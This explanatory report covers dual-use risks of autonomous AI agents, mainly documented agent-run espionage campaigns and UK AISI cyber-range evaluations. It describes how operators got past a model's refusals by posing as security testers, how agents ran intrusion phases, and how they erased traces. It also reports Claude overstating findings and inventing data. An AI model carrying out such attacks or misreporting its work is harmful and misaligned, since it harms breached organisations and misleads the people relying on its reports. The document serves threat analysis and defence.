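# Dual-Use Risks of Autonomous AI Agents: Economic Espionage, Influence Operations and Automated Decisions in Adversarial Settings

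## AI agents and dual use

An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses software tools and reads the results in a loop until a task is complete. It can take an instruction such as "find out what our competitors charge", work on it for an hour and return with a report, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process expenses and do research. The same abilities are useful for economic espionage (the covert theft of trade secrets or commercial know-how), influence operations (efforts to shape opinion by deception, usually hiding who is behind them) and military planning. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude models for spying.

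### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The user states a goal, and the model writes a plan. It then requests a tool, such as a web search for particular terms, in a format the scaffold recognises. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model checks the results against the plan, revises the plan if a step failed or the results contain something unexpected, and requests the next tool. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent asks whether it may look up the company's expense policy. With permission, it does so, updates its plan and continues.

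*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into eight stages: perception (parsing the request), retrieval of stored information, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result, and reflection, in which the model evaluates its own output. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, while others repeat action selection, execution and observation many times within a single plan.

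Long tasks also need memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The simplest form is the running record of the conversation. A more elaborate form is a database that the agent writes to and searches in later sessions, so it can compare today's findings with last month's.

An agent can also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, often copies of the same model working in parallel. In the most common arrangement Shahriar and colleagues found, one agent divides the work and others carry it out. Delegating saves time but makes the system harder to supervise. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that each sub-agent can malfunction or be attacked separately, and that stopping an agent may require stopping its sub-agents too. At the time, they knew of no way to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent.

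### One research task and four users

Developers most often advertise agents for researching and synthesizing information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found this use in the marketing of 12 of the 30 prominent agents it examined. Suppose a heat-pump manufacturer asks such an agent whether to enter the Polish market. The agent plans to identify the firms already selling there, find their prices, read customer reviews, check the subsidy rules and write up the result. It searches, opens pages and saves each price in a table with its source. Two competitors publish no prices, so the agent changes its plan and takes their prices from retailers' sites. It then writes a report with a recommendation and a list of gaps in the information.

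A spy, a propagandist and a military planner could all use this same sequence with different material, each adding something at the end.

| Step | Manufacturer | Spy | Propagandist | Military planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Competitors and prices | Firms that hold a technology, and their staff | Groups, their grievances and where they talk | An opponent's forces and supplies |
| Read | Web pages, reviews | Web pages, later stolen files | Posts and comments | Intelligence reports, sensor data |
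| Store | Table of prices | File on each target | Profile of each audience | Picture of the situation |
| Report | Advice to the board | Summary for a client or agency | Themes to push | Options for a commander |
| Added step | None | Covert entry and theft | Publication through false personas | Orders to units |

The first four rows can run on the same model and scaffold and mostly the same tools. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, describe the propagandist's column as feasible in the near term, with agents that profile an audience through social media, generate content to fit it and amplify that content across platforms. For the planner's column they cite Thunderforge, a project for which the US military's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract in March 2025. Thunderforge's agents are supposed to simulate wargames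 and refine proposed courses of action. Military planning can be lawful, so the worry there is less about misuse than about the quality of decisions when someone is trying to undermine them.

### Dual use, uplift and adversarial settings

A capability is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. These uses overlap heavily in computer security. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers, which included 113 systems that apply agents to security work. Of these systems, 60 (53%) had directly offensive or broadly dual-use capabilities. Much of this overlap is deliberate, because an agent that tests a company's defences with the company's permission has to do what an intruder does. The count reflects what researchers choose to build and publish, so it doesn't measure how often people misuse such systems.

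Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. An expert and a beginner may get very different amounts of uplift from the same agent. Shahriar and colleagues identify three sources of uplift in attack agents: lower cost, more work in parallel, and less need for expertise. In one experiment they cite, an agent exploited known software flaws for about $8.80 each, while a human expert would have cost an estimated 2.8 times as much. According to Chan and colleagues, the user's own expertise limits the result less when no person has to guide each step.

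Much of the uplift seems to come from the scaffold. When researchers removed the planning layer from HPTSA, a system that sends specialised sub-agents after different kinds of website flaw, its success rate on a single attempt fell by a factor of 13. Another team found that models which often refused offensive tasks when asked directly completed them inside a scaffold. Both results come from research settings. On actual misuse, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports the company's judgement that single operators have run campaigns against many victims that would have required skilled teams a year earlier. This judgement is an investigator's comparison with the past and has no control group.

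In an adversarial setting, an opponent observes, deceives or counters the system making decisions. The heat-pump makers in the example mostly ignore the agent that reads their websites, but network defenders, platforms that hunt for fake accounts and enemy armies try to counter an agent used against them. Rickli and Knappe list some of the ways an opponent can interfere, including decoys, false sensor readings, corrupted entries in an agent's memory, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. They argue that the agent's benefit disappears if the opponent controls the sensors. An agent's record on cooperative tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent, whether an attacker or anyone else uses it.

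### Three degrees of delegation

Users can delegate to a model in three degrees:

- The model advises. It suggests a search or drafts a message, and a person does everything that affects the outside world.
- The model acts while a person makes each decision, typically by approving or refusing every tool call.
- The model runs unattended. A person sets the goal and looks at the outcome.

The same model can work in all three ways, depending on its permissions, and products also combine them. Staufer and colleagues grade agents on a five-level scale, from the user directing everything to the user only observing, and place browser agents at the top two levels. Some browser agents ask for approval only at risky steps such as logins and payments.

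Step-by-step approval is weaker in practice than in theory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company also paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the research vendor replaced one harmless permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already seen fifty or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, but these caveats probably don't fully explain such a low refusal rate. Since August 2026, the classifier has replaced the human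 approver by default in new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans for the coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls on the company's API. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. In Anthropic's coding agent, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching its work.

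Offensive agents are far more often autonomous than defensive ones among the systems that Shahriar and colleagues graded. Of the 47 offensive systems, 39 run from start to finish with little or no human intervention, compared with 5 of the 35 defensive ones. Defenders limit autonomy because a mistake, such as cutting a healthy server off the network, harms the organisation they are protecting. Real attackers also use agents with fairly little human involvement. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations it covers, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

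### What agents' tools can do

An agent can do only what its tools allow, however much its user delegates to it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the publicly available tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used a language model to discard entries that were not servers. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools in total and covered November 2024 to February 2026.

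A language model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Of the published tools, 51% were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. However, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months, mainly because developers adopted tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

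Downloads are a rough proxy for tool use because they show that someone installed a server, not whether an agent ever called its tools. Stein also had download data for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular server with many action tools can shift the total substantially. The data also exclude private tools. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

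Stein derives five attributes of tools that widen what agents can do, and with it the risk:

- The tool acts, where another would only read.
- It works in an open environment such as the web, where a narrower tool reaches a single service. General-purpose tools of this kind grew from 41% to 50% of downloads.
- It serves high-stakes work. Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes, but servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.
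- People use it at scale, across many kinds of work and many countries. So far use is lopsided: software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads, and the United States for about half.
- An AI system helped to write it. The share of new servers with signs of this rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, which means that human effort limits the supply of tools less and less.

The market-research agent needs little more than perception tools and somewhere to save a file. Breaking into a network or publishing through false personas requires action tools, but general-purpose ones are enough. It is therefore hard to infer an agent's purpose from its tools. Stein notes that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and an obvious risk. A browser tool can fetch a file the user needs or malware.

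### Why a single request reveals little about intent

A recruiter, a journalist, a sales team or a spy might ask an AI agent to read a company's website and list the engineers it names, with their job titles. The wording of the request would not show which of them sent it, and refusing it would mostly affect recruiters, journalists and sales teams. Any harm would come from what the user does with the list afterwards. Stein makes the more general point that some actions are harmful only in combination.

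Often nobody sees how an agent's actions combine. Chan and colleagues observe that a tool provider knows only about activity involving its own service, so a search engine sees the searches and an email provider sees the emails. The company that runs the model sees more, but may not be able to connect it. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, so it analysed nearly a million tool calls individually. Websites may not even know that an agent is visiting. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and six look to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser.

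Requests that look malicious can also be misleading. One of the riskiest groups of tool calls in Anthropic's sample involved code to steal access keys, disguised as a normal software feature. The company believes that many of these apparent thefts were tests of AI systems. To judge intent, safeguards therefore need to consider the sequence of steps and often who is asking. Anthropic reached a related conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer distinguished high-risk users from low-risk ones, but the way they combined steps into an operation did.

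Blocking the individual steps would be simpler, but defenders need them too. Inside Privacy's summary of the expert report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, gives the example of security agents that look for vulnerabilities before attackers find them. A rule strict enough to stop attackers from searching for vulnerabilities could also stop these agents.

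## How agents carry out network intrusions

The GTG-1002 campaign exploited this overlap between attack and defence. The group split its intrusions into small technical tasks that each looked like ordinary security work, and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, while banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic's report covers an agent-run intrusion from target selection to data theft, so it is a useful baseline for the cases that followed in 2026.

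### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, but does not give its evidence for this in the full report.

GTG-1002 wrote little new attack software. It mainly built a scaffold that connected Claude to open-source tools that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The scaffold kept track of each intrusion, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions, while sub-agents carried out the individual tasks. Anthropic divides the work into six phases.

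| Phase | The model's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup | Very little | Chose targets and persuaded the model to take part |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at the same time and listed possible weak points | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding a way in | Identified a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and reported its findings | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
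| 4. Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted their contents by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of every phase | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

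Claude's own safeguards should have stopped the campaign during setup. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. The deception lasted long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. People therefore supplied between 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples.

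Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At the operation's peak, Claude made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. It also read far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining techniques to a person.

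The 80–90% figure describes labour, but people kept most of the control by deciding whom to attack, when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, which stolen credentials to use and what to take. In terms of the three degrees of delegation, the model ran unattended within a phase and stopped for approval before the steps that mattered most to the operators.

The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these false reports as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But it gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the time the agents saved was spent checking their reports.

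### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security researchers were sceptical of the report when it came out in November 2025. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, the traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. He also expected existing defences to catch the open-source tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the model would do what attackers wanted when other users got refusals and made-up answers.

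Beaumont's complaint about evidence was fair. Anthropic named no victims, and nobody outside the company and the organisations it informed could check the number of intrusions or the 80–90% estimate. Later cases can't confirm those figures, but they support the more general claim that agents can carry out most steps of an intrusion. Some of this evidence comes from investigators independent of Anthropic. One security firm found an attacker's server with records of what the agent had done. Anthropic has also published indicators for several of its 2026 cases.

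Attackers learned to work around unreliable models, which at least partly answers Tentler's question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that told its agents to require evidence for each finding, a Russian-speaking criminal who had findings tested again before they entered a report, and a French-speaking hacktivist who used sub-agents to vet findings from different models. Checking findings is easier in hacking than in many other fields because a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. Attackers can also choose a model that rarely refuses.

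The critics were mostly right that the techniques were not new. Anthropic itself said the group's custom development focused on integrating existing tools. But ordinary intrusions can still be a serious problem in large numbers, particularly if one operator can supervise many at once.

### GTG-10007 and the spread of the method

By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's methods in use among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download a public framework, such as PentAGI, with much of the same scaffold. The French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, automated much of its spying on Ukrainian and European targets.

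Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are. The operators in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a sustained espionage operation and says that what it collected matched state intelligence priorities. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive security job at a Chinese company. Anthropic does not identify a government agency that employed the operators.

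The group ran five lines of work in parallel: intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments, research into flaws in security products, malware development, and upkeep of a system for collecting intelligence. For reconnaissance and for work inside a network, a lead agent typically divided the job and sent the parts to many sub-agents at once.

The sessions shared a memory that held target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions, so an agent could resume a campaign without a person explaining it again. Each round of reconnaissance added its results to this memory and expanded the target list for the next round. GTG-1002 had also kept context over several days, but GTG-10007 used it to run a standing programme that continued while its operators were away.

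Thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule, downloading material from social media accounts and chosen websites, including US military and government pages such as contract notices. Other software summarised and scored the material, then delivered digests in the style of intelligence reports to an internal portal. This was the most autonomous part of the operation, and it resembles the market research that the heat-pump manufacturer might order. The material was publicly accessible, although the agents bypassed websites' barriers against bots.

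The research into software flaws was more worrying. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which are flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The group tested its attack code on lab copies of the products and confirmed several zero-days in a major product that companies use to detect intruders. The criticism that agents only repeat known techniques doesn't fully apply to this work.

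GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, accessed a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. However, Anthropic found that the operators focused their hands-on work only on victims in China. The automated workflows may have carried out the theft from the Southeast Asian agency, but Anthropic does not explain how the two findings fit together.

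### The Silent Lynx server

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but not when an attacker uses someone else's model. In November 2026 the Singapore-based security firm CloudSEK described such a case, after it found an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, a hacking group active since at least 2022. According to *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026), the server held more than a dozen gigabytes of data, including stolen documents, hacking tools and records of how the operator had used an AI agent.

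The agent was Hermes, an open-source program that the operator had configured to act as an expert in offensive security. It ran mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The operator wrote to it in Russian through a Telegram bot and so could direct it from a phone. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces of its activity. The operator had allowed it to run certain potentially destructive commands without asking for approval.

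Silent Lynx had extensive access to Tajikistan's national railway network from at least mid-August until early October. The group then used one railway employee's credentials to log into the platform Tajik ministries use to exchange official documents. It built automated tools to download files in bulk and took thousands of documents that the Defence Ministry had received or processed in 2026. It also obtained information about more than 100 government organisations and their employees. CloudSEK also found evidence of a compromised Uzbek government server.

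These records come from the attacker's side, so they are better evidence of what the agent did than a count of requests. But they don't show how much the agent added. Silent Lynx had been spying on governments for years without Hermes, and a single login that gave access to a national document system would have been valuable to any intruder.

CloudSEK has medium confidence that the group has ties to Kazakhstan, based on the Russian-language messages and on test connections from a residential internet provider in the country. Antoniuk notes that these findings do not establish a connection to the Kazakh government.

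### The attack Google called fully automated

On 16 November 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used an AI system it calls exploit_agent to run what it considers the first fully automated cyberattack. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* reports that the hackers were targeting France. Otto (2026) adds in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such AI tools can succeed on their own but leave noisy forensic traces because they sacrifice stealth for speed.

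Which attack counts as the first depends on how much human involvement is allowed. Anthropic had already called GTG-1002 the first documented attack that ran largely without human intervention at scale, but people approved its most important steps. Google makes a stronger claim about its own case. The difference is who, if anyone, makes decisions after the attack starts. Even in Google's case, someone had to build or obtain the system, and presumably someone pointed it at a target.

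Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google now puts the general threat at "Stage 5", where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said that the attacks exploit problems organisations haven't fixed, with much greater speed and scale, and don't depend on groundbreaking methods.

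Google describes attackers using agents to scan new software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update repairs, and build an attack on that flaw. The agent doesn't have to discover the flaw itself, but speed is especially important because the attack works only against organisations that haven't yet installed the update.

### Artex

Artex is a multi-agent framework that a Chinese security engineer released on GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, a user describes a goal in ordinary language and specialised agents turn it into commands, with little human involvement after that. Artex has no model of its own, so the user connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Attackers mostly chose models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which combine reasonable ability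 with low cost and showed no observable guardrails when users presented their requests as security testing.

Artex's developer, who publishes as Autumn-27, said the tool was for authorised testing. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that he denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed the public code in October. By then, other people had copies. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) cites a security company that sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified versions. One altered copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that could give outsiders control of the would-be attacker's computer.

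Counts of Artex installations have risen since the developer withdrew the code, but they are hard to interpret. The FBI cited more than 1,600 control consoles visible on the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a later count, taken from The Hacker News, of 8,427 consoles in data from June to late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The later count covers nearly six months while the FBI's is a snapshot, so the two aren't comparable, and some of the consoles belong to researchers and security testers.

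Both criminals and state groups have used Artex. In an alert, the FBI describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people. It also reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. YAC News notes that most of the alert's case detail comes from private companies, and that the three-hour figure comes from Microsoft.

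The FBI's description of another case changed after publication. According to the original alert, Artex compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version reprinted six days later in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) gives the same number but describes only attempted sign-ins, which may have done no damage.

### The breaches of US agencies

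On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials believed hackers tied to China were most likely behind recent breaches at several agencies, and that the hackers had used Artex. The agencies have publicly confirmed only part of this. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) separates the public statements from those of unnamed sources.

| System | Public statement by an agency | Unnamed officials and people briefed on the cases |
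|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence, which the CIA and other agencies use | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed an intrusion | Some unclassified data was exposed; China-linked hackers most likely broke in |
| The FBI's National Crime Information Center, a police database | None | The FBI was investigating an apparent breach; China-linked hackers most likely broke in |
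| Agriculture Department payment systems | The department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced farm payment applications offline | China-linked hackers most likely broke in |

The officials seem surest about the breach of the intelligence system. They told the newspaper they were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers were responsible, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). No US agency has publicly attributed any of the three breaches to China. The officials did not say whether the hackers worked for the Chinese security ministry, the military or a contractor.

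The officials base their view on the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets. The use of Artex is weak evidence of identity by itself. According to YAC News, Microsoft has seen six groups use it, two working for the Chinese state, two for North Korea and two criminal. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, examined a server that the hackers appeared to rent and found activity during Chinese working hours. That is consistent with the officials' view, but the hackers could have imitated those hours or lived elsewhere in the same time zone. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said that his government opposed the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China.

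The breaches may be less serious than the names of the agencies suggest. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story, refers to "classified" CIA and FBI systems in its headline but describes the networks as "sensitive" in the text. Other accounts agree that the intelligence system was unclassified. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* summarises a Nextgov report in which officials said classified systems had not been affected. Reuters could not independently verify the New York Times report. According to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026), the Times itself noted that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

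The FBI's alert of 13 November does not confirm these breaches. It lists government among the sectors that Artex users had targeted, but mentions no breach of a US agency. On 5 December the bureau issued a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), which presents Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the targets. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI again named neither the agencies nor the attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went a little further that week, saying it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including at federal civilian agencies.

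Some reports also mentioned these warnings alongside a series of American technology outages in mid-November, which affected Microsoft services, air traffic and banks. Stanton (2026) examined the connection in *What is ARTEX?* and found no evidence as of 17 November linking the outages to Artex.

How much the agents did in the agency breaches is unknown. Officials told the Times that AI most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, which is a judgement about speed rather than autonomy. Nobody has published a record of these breaches like the one CloudSEK obtained from the Silent Lynx server, so the breaches are better evidence that state hackers use agent frameworks than of what the frameworks can do unaided.

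### Degrees of delegation and degrees of harm

The documented cases differ in what people decided and in what the agents could do between those decisions.

| Case | People's decisions | Work that ran without them | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Lynx | Instructions to the agent, sent by phone | Execution of commands, including some destructive ones | Thousands of Tajik Defence Ministry documents |
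| GTG-1002 | Targets, break-ins, use of credentials, data to take | Nearly everything between those decisions | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| GTG-10007 | Design of the workflows and hands-on work in Chinese networks | Scheduled collection, reconnaissance, research into flaws | Data thefts from an education company and a government agency, access to a retailer, possible zero-days |
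| Artex attacks in general | Targets and objectives | Most steps from reconnaissance to theft | Varies; data on about 67,000 people in South Korea |
| Google's case | Probably the target and the launch | The attack itself | An automated attack with noisy traces |

Greater autonomy didn't always mean greater harm. Silent Lynx apparently had a person in regular contact with its agent, yet it obtained a government's internal correspondence. GTG-10007's collection agents could run without anyone present, but they mostly gathered public pages.

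In a simple model, the expected harm of an intrusion campaign is roughly H = N × p × d, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage from a success. The effect of autonomy therefore depends on how p and d change as N grows. To use invented figures, a careful team that makes 10 attempts, succeeds 40% of the time and does 100 units of damage per success has an expected harm of 400. An autonomous system might make 200 attempts, succeed 5% of the time and do only 20 units of damage per success because defenders notice it sooner, for an expected harm of 200. If it did 50 units of damage per success, its expected harm would be 500.

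The FBI says Artex lets small groups run several campaigns at once, on a scale they couldn't manage before.

The effect on p is mixed. FBI analysts found that Artex generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms, and in one set of observations security software blocked its attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network. But an alarm helps little if the intruder finishes before anyone can respond. Against an organisation with old, unpatched flaws and nobody on duty at night, a noisy attack may work as well as a quiet one.

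Damage depends mainly on what the intruder reaches and how long the access lasts. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs the US offensive cyber company Twenty, said Artex's users are "trading off on stealth" and "trading off on depth". That is a serious drawback for a spy who wants to read a ministry's correspondence for months. Human judgement can also increase the damage, because people know which documents their government wants. The human approvals in GTG-1002 probably made the campaign more useful to its sponsors.

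Criminals who steal data for ransom lose much less from being detected, since they announce the theft themselves. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Autonomy probably adds the most harm in attacks like this one, where the intruder needs only a few hours of access and one break-in exposes many other organisations.

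## How hacking skill and actual misuse are measured

Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, and nobody knows all three. Researchers can measure the success rate under known conditions by setting an agent to attack a simulated network, but these tests don't cover the offender's work of choosing a victim, getting access to a model and staying hidden. Companies and governments keep records of what real offenders did, which give some idea of attempts and damage but include only the offenders whom investigators detected.

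### How a cyber range works

Early tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run such tests since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests one skill in isolation and doesn't show whether a model can combine the dozens of steps an intrusion requires. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that puzzles poorly reflect how defenders monitor their systems.

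A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence. In AISI's early ranges, experts arranged machines, services and flaws in a chain, so that the agent needed the result of each step to take the next. The agent starts with a goal, access to the network and a limit on the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can use. Evaluators then count the steps it completes, or check only whether it reached the goal.

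AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

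*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The samples are too small to show that the success rate doubled from the earlier 3 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. The average number of steps completed is a better measure here because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

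A failure can also be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI concluded from the April results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The test range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms.

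### The Zero Energy results

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and many of the protections that security specialists recommend. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted no route in, so the agent had to find its own way to administrative control of the research area.

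Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, an approach AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

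Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from the technical report:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation.
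- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

The router mistake and the missing defenders probably matter most. The mistake let the agents skip a stage that AISI had meant to include, and a competent security team would have time to notice something during a 15-hour run. On the other hand, the network lacked the users, cloud services and old, half-forgotten systems through which intruders often get into real companies. AISI also expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

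The perfect scores are imprecise, because twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The runs also all used one network, so they provide little evidence of how the same agent would do on others.

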